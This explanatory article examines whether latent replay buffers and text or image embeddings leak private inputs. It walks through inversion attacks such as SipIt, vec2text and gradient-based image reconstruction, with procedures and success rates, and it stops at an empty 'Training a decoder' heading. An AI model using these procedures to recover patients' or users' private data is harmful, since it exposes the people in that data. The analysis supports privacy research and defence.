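# Whether latent representations can be inverted to recover private inputs, and what that means for latent replay

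## What does latent replay store, and why is it said to protect privacy?

Latent replay is a way of training a neural network on data that arrive in stages. The system stores a small sample of each stage as activations, the numbers the network computed at one of its internal layers, instead of as the original images or recordings. During later training it feeds those activations back in at the same layer. This saves computing time and often storage. Some papers, especially in medical imaging, also present it as a way to protect the people in the data, since the original images are not kept. But feature inversion can reconstruct inputs from activations, often recognisably. How much this weakens the privacy claim depends first on what a latent replay system stores.

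### Continual learning and forgetting

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrive in stages, without retraining on everything seen before. For example, a hospital's model may have to cope with a new scanner, or a phone may have to recognise an object its owner has just shown it. Ordinary training uses gradient descent to adjust the weights to reduce the error on the current data. Nothing preserves the settings that earlier data needed, so accuracy on the earlier data collapses, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Class-Incremental Learning*, a survey of methods that add new classes over time, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on ten classes at a time from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With plain fine-tuning, the network's test accuracy fell from 90.8% after the first ten classes to 9.09% after all hundred, about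 the score of a model that knows only the last ten classes it saw.

Replay reduces forgetting by keeping a few old examples in a buffer and mixing them into each new round of training. In the same experiment, replaying stored images raised the final accuracy to 41.01%. *iCaRL* (2016), an early and widely copied replay method, attributes its strong results mainly to the stored images. The drawback is that the buffer holds real photographs, scans or recordings for as long as the system keeps learning.

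### The procedure

Pellegrini, Graffieti and colleagues (2019) named the technique and gave it its standard form in *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning*. They used MobileNetV1, a compact image classifier suited to phones, which had already been trained on a large general image collection.

1. Choose a replay layer. It splits the network into an encoder $e$, which runs from the input up to that layer, and an upper part $g$, so that the output for an input $x$ is $g(e(x))$.
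2. When a batch of data arrives, run the examples through the encoder and copy the activations $z = e(x)$ of a random few into the replay buffer, each with its label $y$.
3. Slow down learning in the encoder, or stop it altogether, and let the upper part learn at full speed.
4. In each later mini-batch (the handful of examples behind a single weight update), run the fresh examples up from the input. At the replay layer, append stored activations to theirs, and send the whole set through the upper part.
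5. Compute the error and pass it back down. For the stored activations, stop this backward pass just before the replay layer.

With $D$ for the new data and $M$ for the buffer, the training loss is

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(g(e(x)),y\big)\;+\;\sum_{(z,y)\in M}\ell\big(g(z),y\big),$$

and the second sum can change only $g$.

Latent replay saves computation because most of each mini-batch comes from the buffer. In the main experiment, each batch of new data held 300 video frames of one object, and the buffer held 1,500 stored patterns, about 1.27% of the full training set. A mini-batch of 128 therefore contained 21 new frames and 107 stored patterns, and only the new frames had to pass through the lower layers. After the $i$-th batch, the system adds $1500/i$ random patterns from that batch to the buffer and drops as many old ones at random, which keeps the batches about equally represented.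 After all 391 batches, the buffer holds activations from about four frames of each short video on average, including the first. This matters for privacy because some records stay in the buffer for the system's whole working life.

Pellegrini and colleagues point out that latent replay is functionally equivalent to replaying the original inputs if the encoder is completely frozen. The encoder would still compute exactly the stored activation from the original image, so the upper layers receive the same input either way.

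If the encoder still changes, the stored activations age, meaning they no longer match what the current encoder would produce for the same image, and the upper layers train on slightly outdated data. This happened even though the team set the encoder's learning rate to zero after the first batch, because its normalisation layers, which rescale activations using running averages, kept adapting to new data. Accuracy ended about four percentage points below replay from raw images. To find the cause, the team fed the old examples in from the input again while still stopping the backward pass at the replay layer. Most of the gap disappeared, which showed that the cause was ageing rather than the frozen weights. Slow change is tolerable because new records keep replacing old ones. The problem is much worse when the encoder trains freely. Zhou and colleagues call the mismatch between old features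 and the new encoder the "fatal problem" of feature replay, and *Prior-Free Continual Learning with Unlabeled Data in the Wild* (2023) raises the same objection. Latent replay therefore usually uses a frozen or nearly frozen encoder, which also makes the buffer easier to invert because one fixed function produced every record in it.

### What the buffer may hold

Papers use "latent replay", "feature replay" and "prototype" for different stored objects, and a privacy claim about one may not hold for another.

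The original version of latent replay stores full activation maps. At the MobileNet layer that Pellegrini and colleagues recommend as a compromise, a map contains 32,768 numbers, compared with 49,152 in the input image, and still has separate values for different regions of the picture. A pooled vector is much smaller because the network averages over all positions and keeps one number per channel, which leaves 1,024 numbers for the same MobileNet. In *Continual Learning with Foundation Models*, Ostapenko, Lesort and colleagues (2022) store similar vectors from large pretrained models. For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, they store the single summary vector known as the [CLS] token. The stored vectors have between 384 and 8,192 numbers, and they do not become outdated because the model's weights and normalisation statistics stay fixed.

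A system can also compress what it stores. Pellegrini and colleagues added a penalty that pulls activations towards zero, which cut the share of non-zero values at one layer from about 52% to about 37% while accuracy rose slightly. They expected a tenfold reduction in storage after adding rounding and lossless compression. Zeroing and rounding discard information but lossless compression does not, so a smaller buffer is not necessarily more private.

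Other systems store only aggregates rather than a record for each example. The simplest is the prototype, the average feature vector of a class. Ostapenko and colleagues test one classifier that needs only prototypes and another that also uses a covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. *WiMoT* (2026), a method for recognising human activity from Wi-Fi signals, stores a count, a mean and a covariance for each class in each environment, with each set computed from at least 42 recordings.

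The last option is to store a model that generates features. *Continual Domain Incremental Learning for Privacy-aware Digital Pathology* (Kumari, Reisenbüchler and Luttner, 2024) fits Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped distributions, to the features of past tissue images and draws artificial features from them for replay. Pellegrini and colleagues had already suggested a generator of activations as future work.

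*Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) defines a "prototype" as a latent vector together with the classifier's raw output scores. The vector may be either the centre of a cluster or the real example nearest to that centre. In the second case, the hospital is storing the features of one patient's scan, although the word "prototype" suggests an average.

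### How privacy entered the argument

Researchers wanted to avoid storing raw data before latent replay existed. *iCaRL* closes with a plan to study systems that cannot keep training data "in raw form, *e.g.* for privacy reasons". *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a different survey from the similarly titled one by Zhou and colleagues, describes "exemplar-free" learning, which stores no images from earlier tasks, as an important property for methods meant to preserve privacy. Both papers treat the raw image as the privacy risk. Under that definition, storing something else solves the problem almost automatically.

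Pellegrini and colleagues argued for latent replay because it saves computation and storage, not because storing latent representations protects privacy. They mention privacy once, in the introduction, as a reason to train on the device instead of on a server. Two years later, *Continual Learning at the Edge*, by Pellegrini, Lomonaco and colleagues, described a finished Android app that keeps 500 pooled vectors in under two megabytes. The paper again credits privacy to learning on the phone. That claim depends on where the data stay, so it would hold equally well if the buffer contained photographs.

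Later work introduced the claim that the stored activations themselves protect privacy. In an appendix on the method's potential, Ostapenko and colleagues cautiously write that storing latent representations "of a privacy-preserving model" may be more secure than storing raw data. The condition matters because the encoders in their experiments are ordinary pretrained image models, chosen for accuracy. Zhou and colleagues make the claim without this condition. They call features "irreversible representations of raw images" and conclude that saving them alleviates privacy issues, but they give no experiment or citation to support the word "irreversible". They do calculate the storage savings. A CIFAR image takes 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 bytes, while their network's feature vector has 64 four-byte numbers and takes 256 bytes, one twelfth as much.

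This size comparison supports a weaker claim than the one it accompanies. Because 256 bytes cannot label every possible 3,072-byte image differently, no method could recover every conceivable image exactly. But a privacy breach requires much less, perhaps a recognisable face or a readable scan, and real photographs are a tiny fraction of conceivable images. The comparison also applies only to a short final vector, not to a mid-network feature map with two thirds as many numbers as the picture.

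In *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, a review of the medical literature, Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) argue that storing features does not by itself protect privacy. They call it "a less concerning direction" than storing images, but warn that someone with access to the model and its latent space could reverse-engineer a patient's record. They note that autoencoders, networks trained to compress an input and restore it, routinely regenerate raw data from latents. They recommend adding real protections such as encryption or differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a released result. Their warning draws on attacks from other settings and they report none against a replay buffer, so the review gives a reason for concern but doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed.

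Despite this warning, some papers still say that their methods protect privacy. *PASS++* (2024), which stores class distributions in feature space, says that it protects privacy "at the basic level because it does not store any raw data". Tasai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Continual Self-Supervised Learning*, a paper on chest CT scans, go further and describe their latent replay as "ensuring data privacy". Their design does not fit that claim well, because they train the encoder together with a decoder that predicts the pixels of hidden image patches from the encoder's features. Anyone who kept the decoder would have a starting point for an inversion model. They then store final-layer features of selected scans, with a vector for each patch. They mention that many existing methods transform, compress or quantise stored features to hinder inversion, but say that they apply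 no such step in this initial investigation.

Other papers from 2025 and 2026 word the privacy claim differently depending on what their systems store. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) applies the method to image generators and gives the original reason for it, limited hardware. The hospital-imaging paper states that its training needs no stored or transmitted raw images, which is true but leaves open what the stored vectors reveal. *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2026) makes the privacy claim indirectly, by arguing that a buffer of raw motion-sensor data is a privacy risk because it holds raw windows "rather than compressed embeddings", and each window is "fully reconstructable".

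Among these papers, those whose methods store aggregates make the most careful privacy claims. *WiMoT* argues that nobody can recover an individual recording from a stored mean and covariance, because many different sets of recordings share the same values. It still calls its protection "qualitative", because aggregates over small groups can reveal something about their members. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) analyzes a covariance-based memory under formal differential privacy and finds the approach workable only when each release draws on many samples. A separate vector for each patient is a more exposed record than an aggregate, yet the papers whose systems store such vectors are less cautious in their privacy claims.

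### What counts as a leak, and how to measure one

An attacker might use a buffer to approximate the original input, which is called reconstruction, or feature inversion when it starts from activations. The attacker might also try to determine whether a given example was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Attribute inference means learning some property of the person, such as age or an illness, and does not necessarily require producing an image.

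A latent replay buffer can leak private information even if its inputs cannot be reconstructed. Suppose an attacker has a patient's scan, the frozen encoder and the buffer. The attacker can run the scan through the encoder and look for a matching activation, which shows whether the scan is in the buffer. If the buffer also stores a diagnosis as the label for each activation, a match reveals the diagnosis too. A low score on the measures below therefore rules out only the harm from reconstruction.

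The simplest measure of reconstruction is the mean squared error between the original $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ over all $N$ pixel values:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 .$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, 255 for ordinary 8-bit images. Higher is closer. A typical pixel error of a tenth of the full range gives 20 dB, and one of about 3% gives 30 dB.

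Both treat every pixel separately, so they poorly measure what a person would see. Shifting a portrait sideways by a few pixels sharply lowers its PSNR, though anyone would still recognise the face. Conversely, when an attack cannot determine a detail, it minimises its squared error by averaging the possibilities, so a featureless blur can score fairly well.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images by average brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$:

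$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}}+c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat{x}}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2+c_2)},$$

with small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ to keep the fraction stable. The score for the image is the average over windows, and identical images score 1. LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between their activations at several layers, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Despite the name it is a distance, so lower means closer. It penalises blur more than PSNR does. It can also be generous to an attack that fills gaps with a generative prior, a pretrained image generator that supplies plausible detail, because a sharp and lifelike face may still be the wrong person's.

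For faces, then, identity needs its own test. *Direct Discrepancy Replay* (2026), a method for detecting forged faces that replays synthetic material, reports several tests and calls them all proxies. One uses a face-recognition network to check whether replayed faces link back to people in the earlier data. Another measures the LPIPS distance from each replayed image to the nearest real face in that data. Two more are membership inference attacks, one using the recognition network's features and the other using LPIPS. The paper reports their results as AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, with 50% for guessing. The method scores 43.36% and 37.60%, the lowest among the methods compared, and the paper counts lower as safer. Below 50%, however, a lower score is less safe, because an attacker who reverses the ranking turns 37.60% into 62.40%.

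## Does an internal representation still determine the input?

Zhou and colleagues called stored features "irreversible", which can mean at least three things. It can mean that several inputs produce exactly the same activations, so no method could tell which was the original. It can mean that the inputs sharing an activation look so different from each other that even a full list of them would reveal little. Or it can mean that the activations determine the input, but finding it would take an unrealistic amount of computing.

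One of these can hold without the others. Encryption with a secret key turns every message into a different ciphertext, so the map is one-to-one, or injective, yet someone without the key cannot read the message. Rounding every pixel of a photograph to the nearest even brightness level is not injective, because many different images round to the same result, but anyone can still see who is in the picture. Knowing that an encoder discards information is therefore not enough to judge whether a replay buffer protects privacy.

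### How lossy activations can give an image away

An encoder that outputs only the average brightness of a four-pixel picture gives 0.5 for pixels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. It also gives 0.5 for four pixels of 0.5 and for a black-and-white checkerboard. If each pixel has 256 possible levels, there are about 4.3 billion pictures but only 1,021 averages, so a typical average is shared by millions of pictures. No attack can determine from the average alone which of them was the input.

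Now suppose the camera photographs only plain cards, each in a single shade. There are 256 such pictures, each with a different average, so the average identifies the picture. The encoder is the same as before, but the attacker's knowledge of which pictures are possible now supplies the missing information.

Real photographs fall between these two cases. They are a tiny fraction of conceivable images because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, edges continue, and faces have a predictable layout. An encoder can therefore map an enormous number of possible images to the same activation while leaving very few plausible photographs for each one. Even the 256-byte feature vector in Zhou and colleagues' size comparison has 2,048 bits, far more than enough to give every photograph ever taken its own code. Whether an activation determines the photograph therefore depends on which details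 the encoder keeps, not on storage size. An encoder trained to classify may drop details that don't help it separate the classes.

Whether a network is invertible depends on which inputs are allowed. Badger (2026) points out in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* that language models are not invertible over all possible numerical inputs, because several of their components map many vectors to the same result. Almost any model is invertible over a finite dataset, since this only requires that no two inputs in the dataset produce the same output. Badger also warns that an input constructed to reproduce a given output need not resemble the original. An attacker who accepts any matching input may therefore end up with noise, and has a much better chance of recovering the original by considering only plausible inputs.

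### A lower limit on pixel error

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, derived a minimum reconstruction error from the attacker's remaining uncertainty. They studied split inference, where a device sends activations to a server. Let $x$ be an input with $d$ values and $z$ its activations. The conditional entropy $H(x|z)$ measures how uncertain $x$ remains for someone who knows $z$. If $\xi$ is the lowest mean squared error that any attack can reach, averaged over the data, then

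$$\xi \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2H(x|z)}{d}\right),$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms.

The bound holds even for an attacker who knows the encoder and the exact probability of every input given the activations. To minimise squared error, this attacker outputs the probability-weighted average of the candidate inputs. The remaining error is the spread of the candidates around that average. Among distributions with a given spread, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so the more entropy the input retains once the activations are known, the larger the minimum spread.

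Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the activations narrow each pixel to a band of width $w$, with every value in the band equally likely and the pixels independent. Then $H(x|z)=d\ln w$, the number of pixels $d$ cancels out, and the bound becomes $w^2/(2\pi e)$, or about $w^2/17.1$. For $w=0.1$, the error is at least 0.00059, so the PSNR is at most about 32 dB. For $w=0.5$, the error is at least 0.0146, so the PSNR is at most about 18 dB. The best guess is the middle of each band, which gives an error of $w^2/12$, so even a perfect attack would be 1.5 dB below the PSNR limit in both cases.

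The bound does not constrain the reconstruction error if the encoder is one-to-one and adds no noise. Only one candidate input then matches the activations, which corresponds to shrinking $w$ to zero. As $w$ shrinks, $\ln w$ falls without limit and the lower bound on the error falls to zero, which any reconstruction satisfies.

The bound can be uninformative even when the encoder loses information. In the four-pixel example, anyone who knows the average and three of the pixels can calculate the fourth. If brightness is continuous, this one exact relation makes the entropy minus infinity, although the attacker still cannot recover the picture. The bound is useful when noise blurs the activations, and Xia and colleagues use it in that setting to train encoders that leave more uncertainty about the input. Standard latent replay stores activations without added noise, so the bound guarantees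 nothing for it.

Even with noise, the calculation also needs $H(x)$, the entropy of the images before anyone sees the activations, which nobody can compute for natural images. Xia and colleagues replaced it with a constant. When they varied the noise on CIFAR-10 images, the error of a trained attack rose roughly exponentially with their entropy estimate. The estimate is therefore useful for ranking encoders, but it does not guarantee a minimum error for any particular encoder.

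A guaranteed minimum pixel error would not ensure anonymity either. Like the shifted portrait, an evenly darkened one stays recognisable despite a low PSNR. Darkening it by 0.2 gives 14 dB, which is worse than the 18 dB cap above. Averaging the error over the whole image can also hide the recovery of a small, sensitive detail. If a number plate fills 1% of a photograph, an attack could recover the plate perfectly and ruin everything else, yet have almost the same total error as an attack that ruined the whole image.

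### Why different texts produce different hidden states

For text, there is a much stronger result about whether the activations determine the input. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at each layer it computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token. There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, while a hidden state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can vary continuously, so every text could have its own hidden state.

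Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost always happens. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the kind of language model that processes text from left to right and predicts the next token. The vocabulary and the maximum text length must be finite. Every component must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final hidden state of the last token of text $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. Then, with probability one, after $T$ training steps,

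$$s\neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T)\neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all texts $s$ and $s'$ at once. A single vector therefore identifies the whole text.

The proof takes two different texts and considers the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights:

$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. One choice of weights that gives the two texts different final vectors therefore rules out the first possibility. If the texts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that make the final vector depend only on that token and its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head, which passes information between positions, can make the last position copy from the first mismatch. The weights that give both texts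 the same vector thus form a set without volume, and random starting weights have zero probability of falling in it. Because there are finitely many pairs of texts, the probability that any pair shares a vector is also zero.

The probability of such a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps, because each gradient-descent step is also a real-analytic map. It can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without volume.

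Someone could still build a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding, the vector that represents a token at the model's input. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Two vectors that the theorem guarantees are different could therefore become identical after rounding.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in practice. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, at every layer of several models and found no collisions. They then took the ten texts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again, no two vectors were identical. These tests cover a tiny fraction of all possible texts, but they include cases chosen to make collisions likely.

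Some latent replay systems round activations to save space. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves that a finite set of vectors stays distinct under any change smaller than half the smallest distance between them. For vectors of $d$ numbers with smallest distance $m$, rounding to multiples of $\delta$ keeps them distinct whenever $\delta<m/\sqrt{d}$. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 4,096 numbers per vector, Nikolaou and colleagues measured a smallest distance of 0.129, so rounding steps below about 0.002 would have kept all their sampled texts distinct. In tests on two families of language models, von Strauss found no collisions with activations rounded to 8 bits and a small number with 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

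The theorem does not extend to the image encoders in most latent replay systems. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. MobileNet, the network in the original latent replay experiments, uses ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero. ReLU is not real-analytic, and it can erase every difference between two inputs over a whole region of possible weights, so collisions are not confined to a set of weights with zero volume.

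### Recovering the text

Even when only one text fits the hidden states, an attacker still has to find it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible texts of ten tokens, far too many to try. SipIt, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built on their theorem, avoids this search by recovering one token at a time. This works because a hidden state in these models depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it. SipIt needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position of one layer.

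1. At the first position, run a candidate token through the model up to the stored layer and compare the result with the stored vector.
2. If they match within a small tolerance, accept the token. Otherwise, try another candidate.
3. At the next position, place each candidate after the tokens already recovered, and compare again.
4. Continue until every position has a token.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "fever", "cough" and "rash", and the hidden states come from the text "cough fever". At the first position, only "cough" reproduces the stored vector. At the second, SipIt tries "cough fever", "cough cough" and "cough rash", and only "cough fever" matches. SipIt needs at most one trial per vocabulary token at each position, or 320,000 trials for the ten-token text. It also tolerates errors in the stored vectors, as long as each error is less than half the smallest distance between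 the vectors of any two candidates at that position.

SipIt uses gradients, which show how changing the candidate would affect the mismatch, to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test texts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took 3,890 seconds. SipIt also recovered every ten-token text from two larger models whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

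Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a method that adjusts a continuous vector at each position and converts it to a token only at the end. From GPT-2's last layer, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly with its standard settings, and 97.5% with more optimisation steps and more candidate tokens. In a direct comparison on 100 texts, SipIt recovered all of them and was at least 27 times faster. Most of the slower method's errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others. It was most reliable on names, technical terms and digits, which are the most likely to be sensitive.

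They also found that an attacker can tell whether a recovery has worked without seeing the original, by running the recovered text through the model and comparing the new hidden states with the stored ones. By the end of a text, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for correct ones.

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether deeper layers are safer because they hold more abstract features, using 479 short texts on Llama-2, a 32-layer model. Unlike SipIt, its attacks search for all the tokens together. At shallow layers, they adjust the input embeddings directly until the resulting hidden states match the original ones. This fails at deep layers because the gradients become enormous, so a second attack builds each embedding from a limited set of basis vectors, which keeps the search stable.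 The table's token score, F1, measures the overlap between recovered and original tokens from 0 to 100.

| Layer | Attack | Texts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | direct search | 52.61% | 88.22 |
| 8 | basis vectors | 48.23% | 82.61 |
| 16 | basis vectors | 31.73% | 69.13 |
| 24 | basis vectors | 27.35% | 75.32 |
| 32 | basis vectors | 3.97% | 55.97 |

These attacks clearly became less successful with depth. The low score at the last layer is more likely because a joint search over all tokens gets harder with depth than because the text is lost. SipIt recovered every test text from the last layer of GPT-2, although the comparison is not exact because the models differ. A defender who tests a deep layer with only one attack could easily mistake a weak search for lost information.

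Long texts are vulnerable too. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation from the middle layer of Llama-3 with an F1 of 86.88. The errors can change the meaning, as when the attack turned "friend" into "boyfriend" in a mental-health prompt. The attack also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, but took about seven times as long.

An attacker without the weights can train a second model to translate hidden states back into text, using examples of both. Dong and colleagues used this method to exactly recover 61.38% of short texts when the training texts came from the same collection as the texts being recovered. On longer texts from a different collection, the figure fell to 13%. Knowing the kind of data in the buffer therefore partly makes up for not knowing the weights.

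### When only one vector remains

SipIt and the attacks on deep layers use a vector for every token, which is the closest text equivalent of storing a full activation map. Many systems keep only one vector per text, as some latent replay systems do for images. SipIt cannot work from a single vector because it recovers tokens in order and checks each one against its own vector. The injectivity theorem still applies if the single vector is the last token's hidden state, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient recovery method for that case to future work. The theorem does not cover an average over all positions.

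Badger measured how much a trained decoder could recover from a single vector, using three pretrained language models and a varied collection of web pages. The decoder identified 34.8% to 40.2% of the tokens in 16-token texts, but only 5.30% to 5.96% in 512-token texts. The second range is barely above the 4.67% that Badger obtained from smaller, untrained models. Badger concludes that these vectors hold relatively little information about the input.

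The low scores don't contradict the theorem that the last-token vector identifies the whole text. The theorem only needs different texts to produce different vectors, however small the difference, while a decoder has to learn what the differences mean. The scores show what this decoder could extract with a limited training budget, and a better method might extract more. But if the differences are tiny, rounding or noise could remove them.

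In Badger's experiments, models trained to reproduce their input stored far more of it in one vector, in the best case enough to recover 99.6% of the tokens in 256-token texts, so the vector's size was not the main limit. How much of the input can be recovered from a stored vector therefore depends heavily on what the encoder was trained to do. This is another reason for caution about encoders trained partly to reconstruct images, like the one Tasai and colleagues used for chest scans.

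Text embeddings, the single vectors that search engines use to compare texts by meaning, have attracted many more attacks. The earliest attacks recovered only an unordered set of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, and uses the difference from the target embedding to correct the guess over several rounds. In its most successful test, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

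Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the vec2text attack on two current commercial embedding services and an older open model. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters and ignored capitalization when counting exact matches. The attack recovered the most text from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small in every category. It recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general prompts, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets from that model. It recovered 31.6% of the health-related prompts from the Mistral service.

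The health figure comes from instructions selected by keyword, not from patient records. Many follow familiar patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may make them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how often the attack would succeed without the embedding, so part of its success may come from learned language patterns. They also allowed at most five rounds of correction and trained each attack only once, so a stronger attack could recover more. Even so, the results show that a single vector can be enough to expose a short text, which can include a name and a diagnosis.

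These attacks also need less preparation than they used to. *ALGEN* (2025) reports that earlier methods needed between 100,000 and several million pairs of texts and embeddings for training, while its own method needs only a few pairs to align the target embeddings with the attacker's. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) needs no separate training for each embedding model, but it recovers the main meaning more than the exact words. However, every reconstruction attack in the overview by *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) still requires either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

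Attacks that start from only a model's output are weaker still. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) used a model's weights and the scores it assigns to possible next tokens to recover natural texts of up to 17 tokens. Text length and vocabulary size affected the difficulty more than model size did.

A system can average token vectors in small groups, a middle option between keeping one vector per token and one per text. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) tests a design that averages every four tokens and adds noise. An attack that repeatedly adjusts a guess to match the stored vectors failed to recover meaningful wording. Because the test combined both, it does not show how much protection averaging alone would give.

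## How does an attacker reconstruct an input from its activations?

SipIt can try every token at a position until one matches the activations, because a vocabulary is finite. This kind of search is impractical for images, since a single pixel of a colour photograph has about 16.8 million possible values and neighbouring pixels affect the same activations. Attacks on image encoders therefore use gradients to search for a matching image, train a network to invert the activations, or use an image generator to fill in details the activations don't determine. Which of these methods an attacker can use depends on what they know about the encoder.

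### White-box and black-box access

A white-box attacker knows the encoder's architecture and weights, so they can run any image through it and calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the activations. A black-box attacker has only pairs of images and activations, usually collected by submitting images to the encoder and recording its output. A white-box attacker can also use black-box attacks, because they can generate as many pairs as they like by running the encoder.

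*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) argues that white-box access has become a more reasonable assumption because many systems now use frozen encoders that anyone can download.

*Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) also studied an attacker who cannot query the encoder but has the upper layers $g$ and some labelled images. This attacker trains a substitute encoder until $g$ assigns the right labels to its activations, then inverts the real activations as though the substitute had produced them. On CIFAR-10 this worked only at the first convolutional layer, and only if the attacker knew the original training set or the encoder's structure.

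### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to find out what image classifiers retain about their inputs, not to attack anyone. Their method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the activations match a target. With $z$ for the target activations and $e$ for the encoder, it looks for

$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\;\lVert e(x)-z\rVert^2+\lambda R(x).$$

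The first term measures how far the candidate's activations are from the target. The second penalises images that do not look natural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The main penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x)=\sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ controls the penalty on sharp edges relative to gradual ones. A jump from black to white between two neighbouring pixels adds 1 to the penalty whatever the value of $\beta$. Spreading the same change over ten equal steps still adds 1 if $\beta=1$, but only 0.1 if $\beta=2$. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose $\beta=2$ because $\beta=1$ left isolated spikes in the image, and they accepted softer edges as a result.

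He and colleagues used almost the same objective, with $\beta=1$, to attack split inference:

1. Start from a uniform grey image.
2. Run it through the encoder and compute the objective.
3. Pass the error back through the encoder to find how each pixel should change. The encoder's weights stay fixed.
4. Adjust the pixels slightly and repeat, 500 times for a shallow layer or 5,000 times for a deep one.

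Suppose an encoder outputs only the sum of two pixels, and the stored activation is 1. A search that starts from pixels of 0.2 and 0.4 begins with a sum that is 0.4 too low. Both pixels affect the sum equally, so the search raises each by 0.2 and stops at 0.4 and 0.6. These pixels match the activation exactly, but the original pixels may have been 0.9 and 0.1. A search that starts from 0.5 and 0.1 stops at 0.7 and 0.3 instead. Adding the smoothness penalty would pull either result towards two equal pixels, which is a better guess for most photographs but would be wrong if the original pixels were 0.9 and 0.1.

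Real encoders have the same problem at deep layers, where many different images produce nearly the same activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search several times on the 1,000 numbers from the last layer of a classifier and got a different image each time. Reconstructions of a flamingo contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. When they reduced the smoothness penalty, the activations still matched closely but the images barely looked natural. The search failed to recover the photograph because other images also matched its activations closely.

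He et al. recommend a larger $\lambda$ at deeper layers because the activations there contain less information about the pixels. But total variation only favours smoothness, so it doesn't favour a face over a smooth blob. The search can also get stuck in one of the objective's many local minima, where every small change makes the match worse even though a much better image exists elsewhere.

As with text, a failed search does not prove that the information is gone. Lei and colleagues ran tests on CLIP, a widely used image encoder. From the last layer's activations, the plain search produced images barely related to the originals, but a search with a better image prior produced much closer ones from the same activations.

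### Training a decoder

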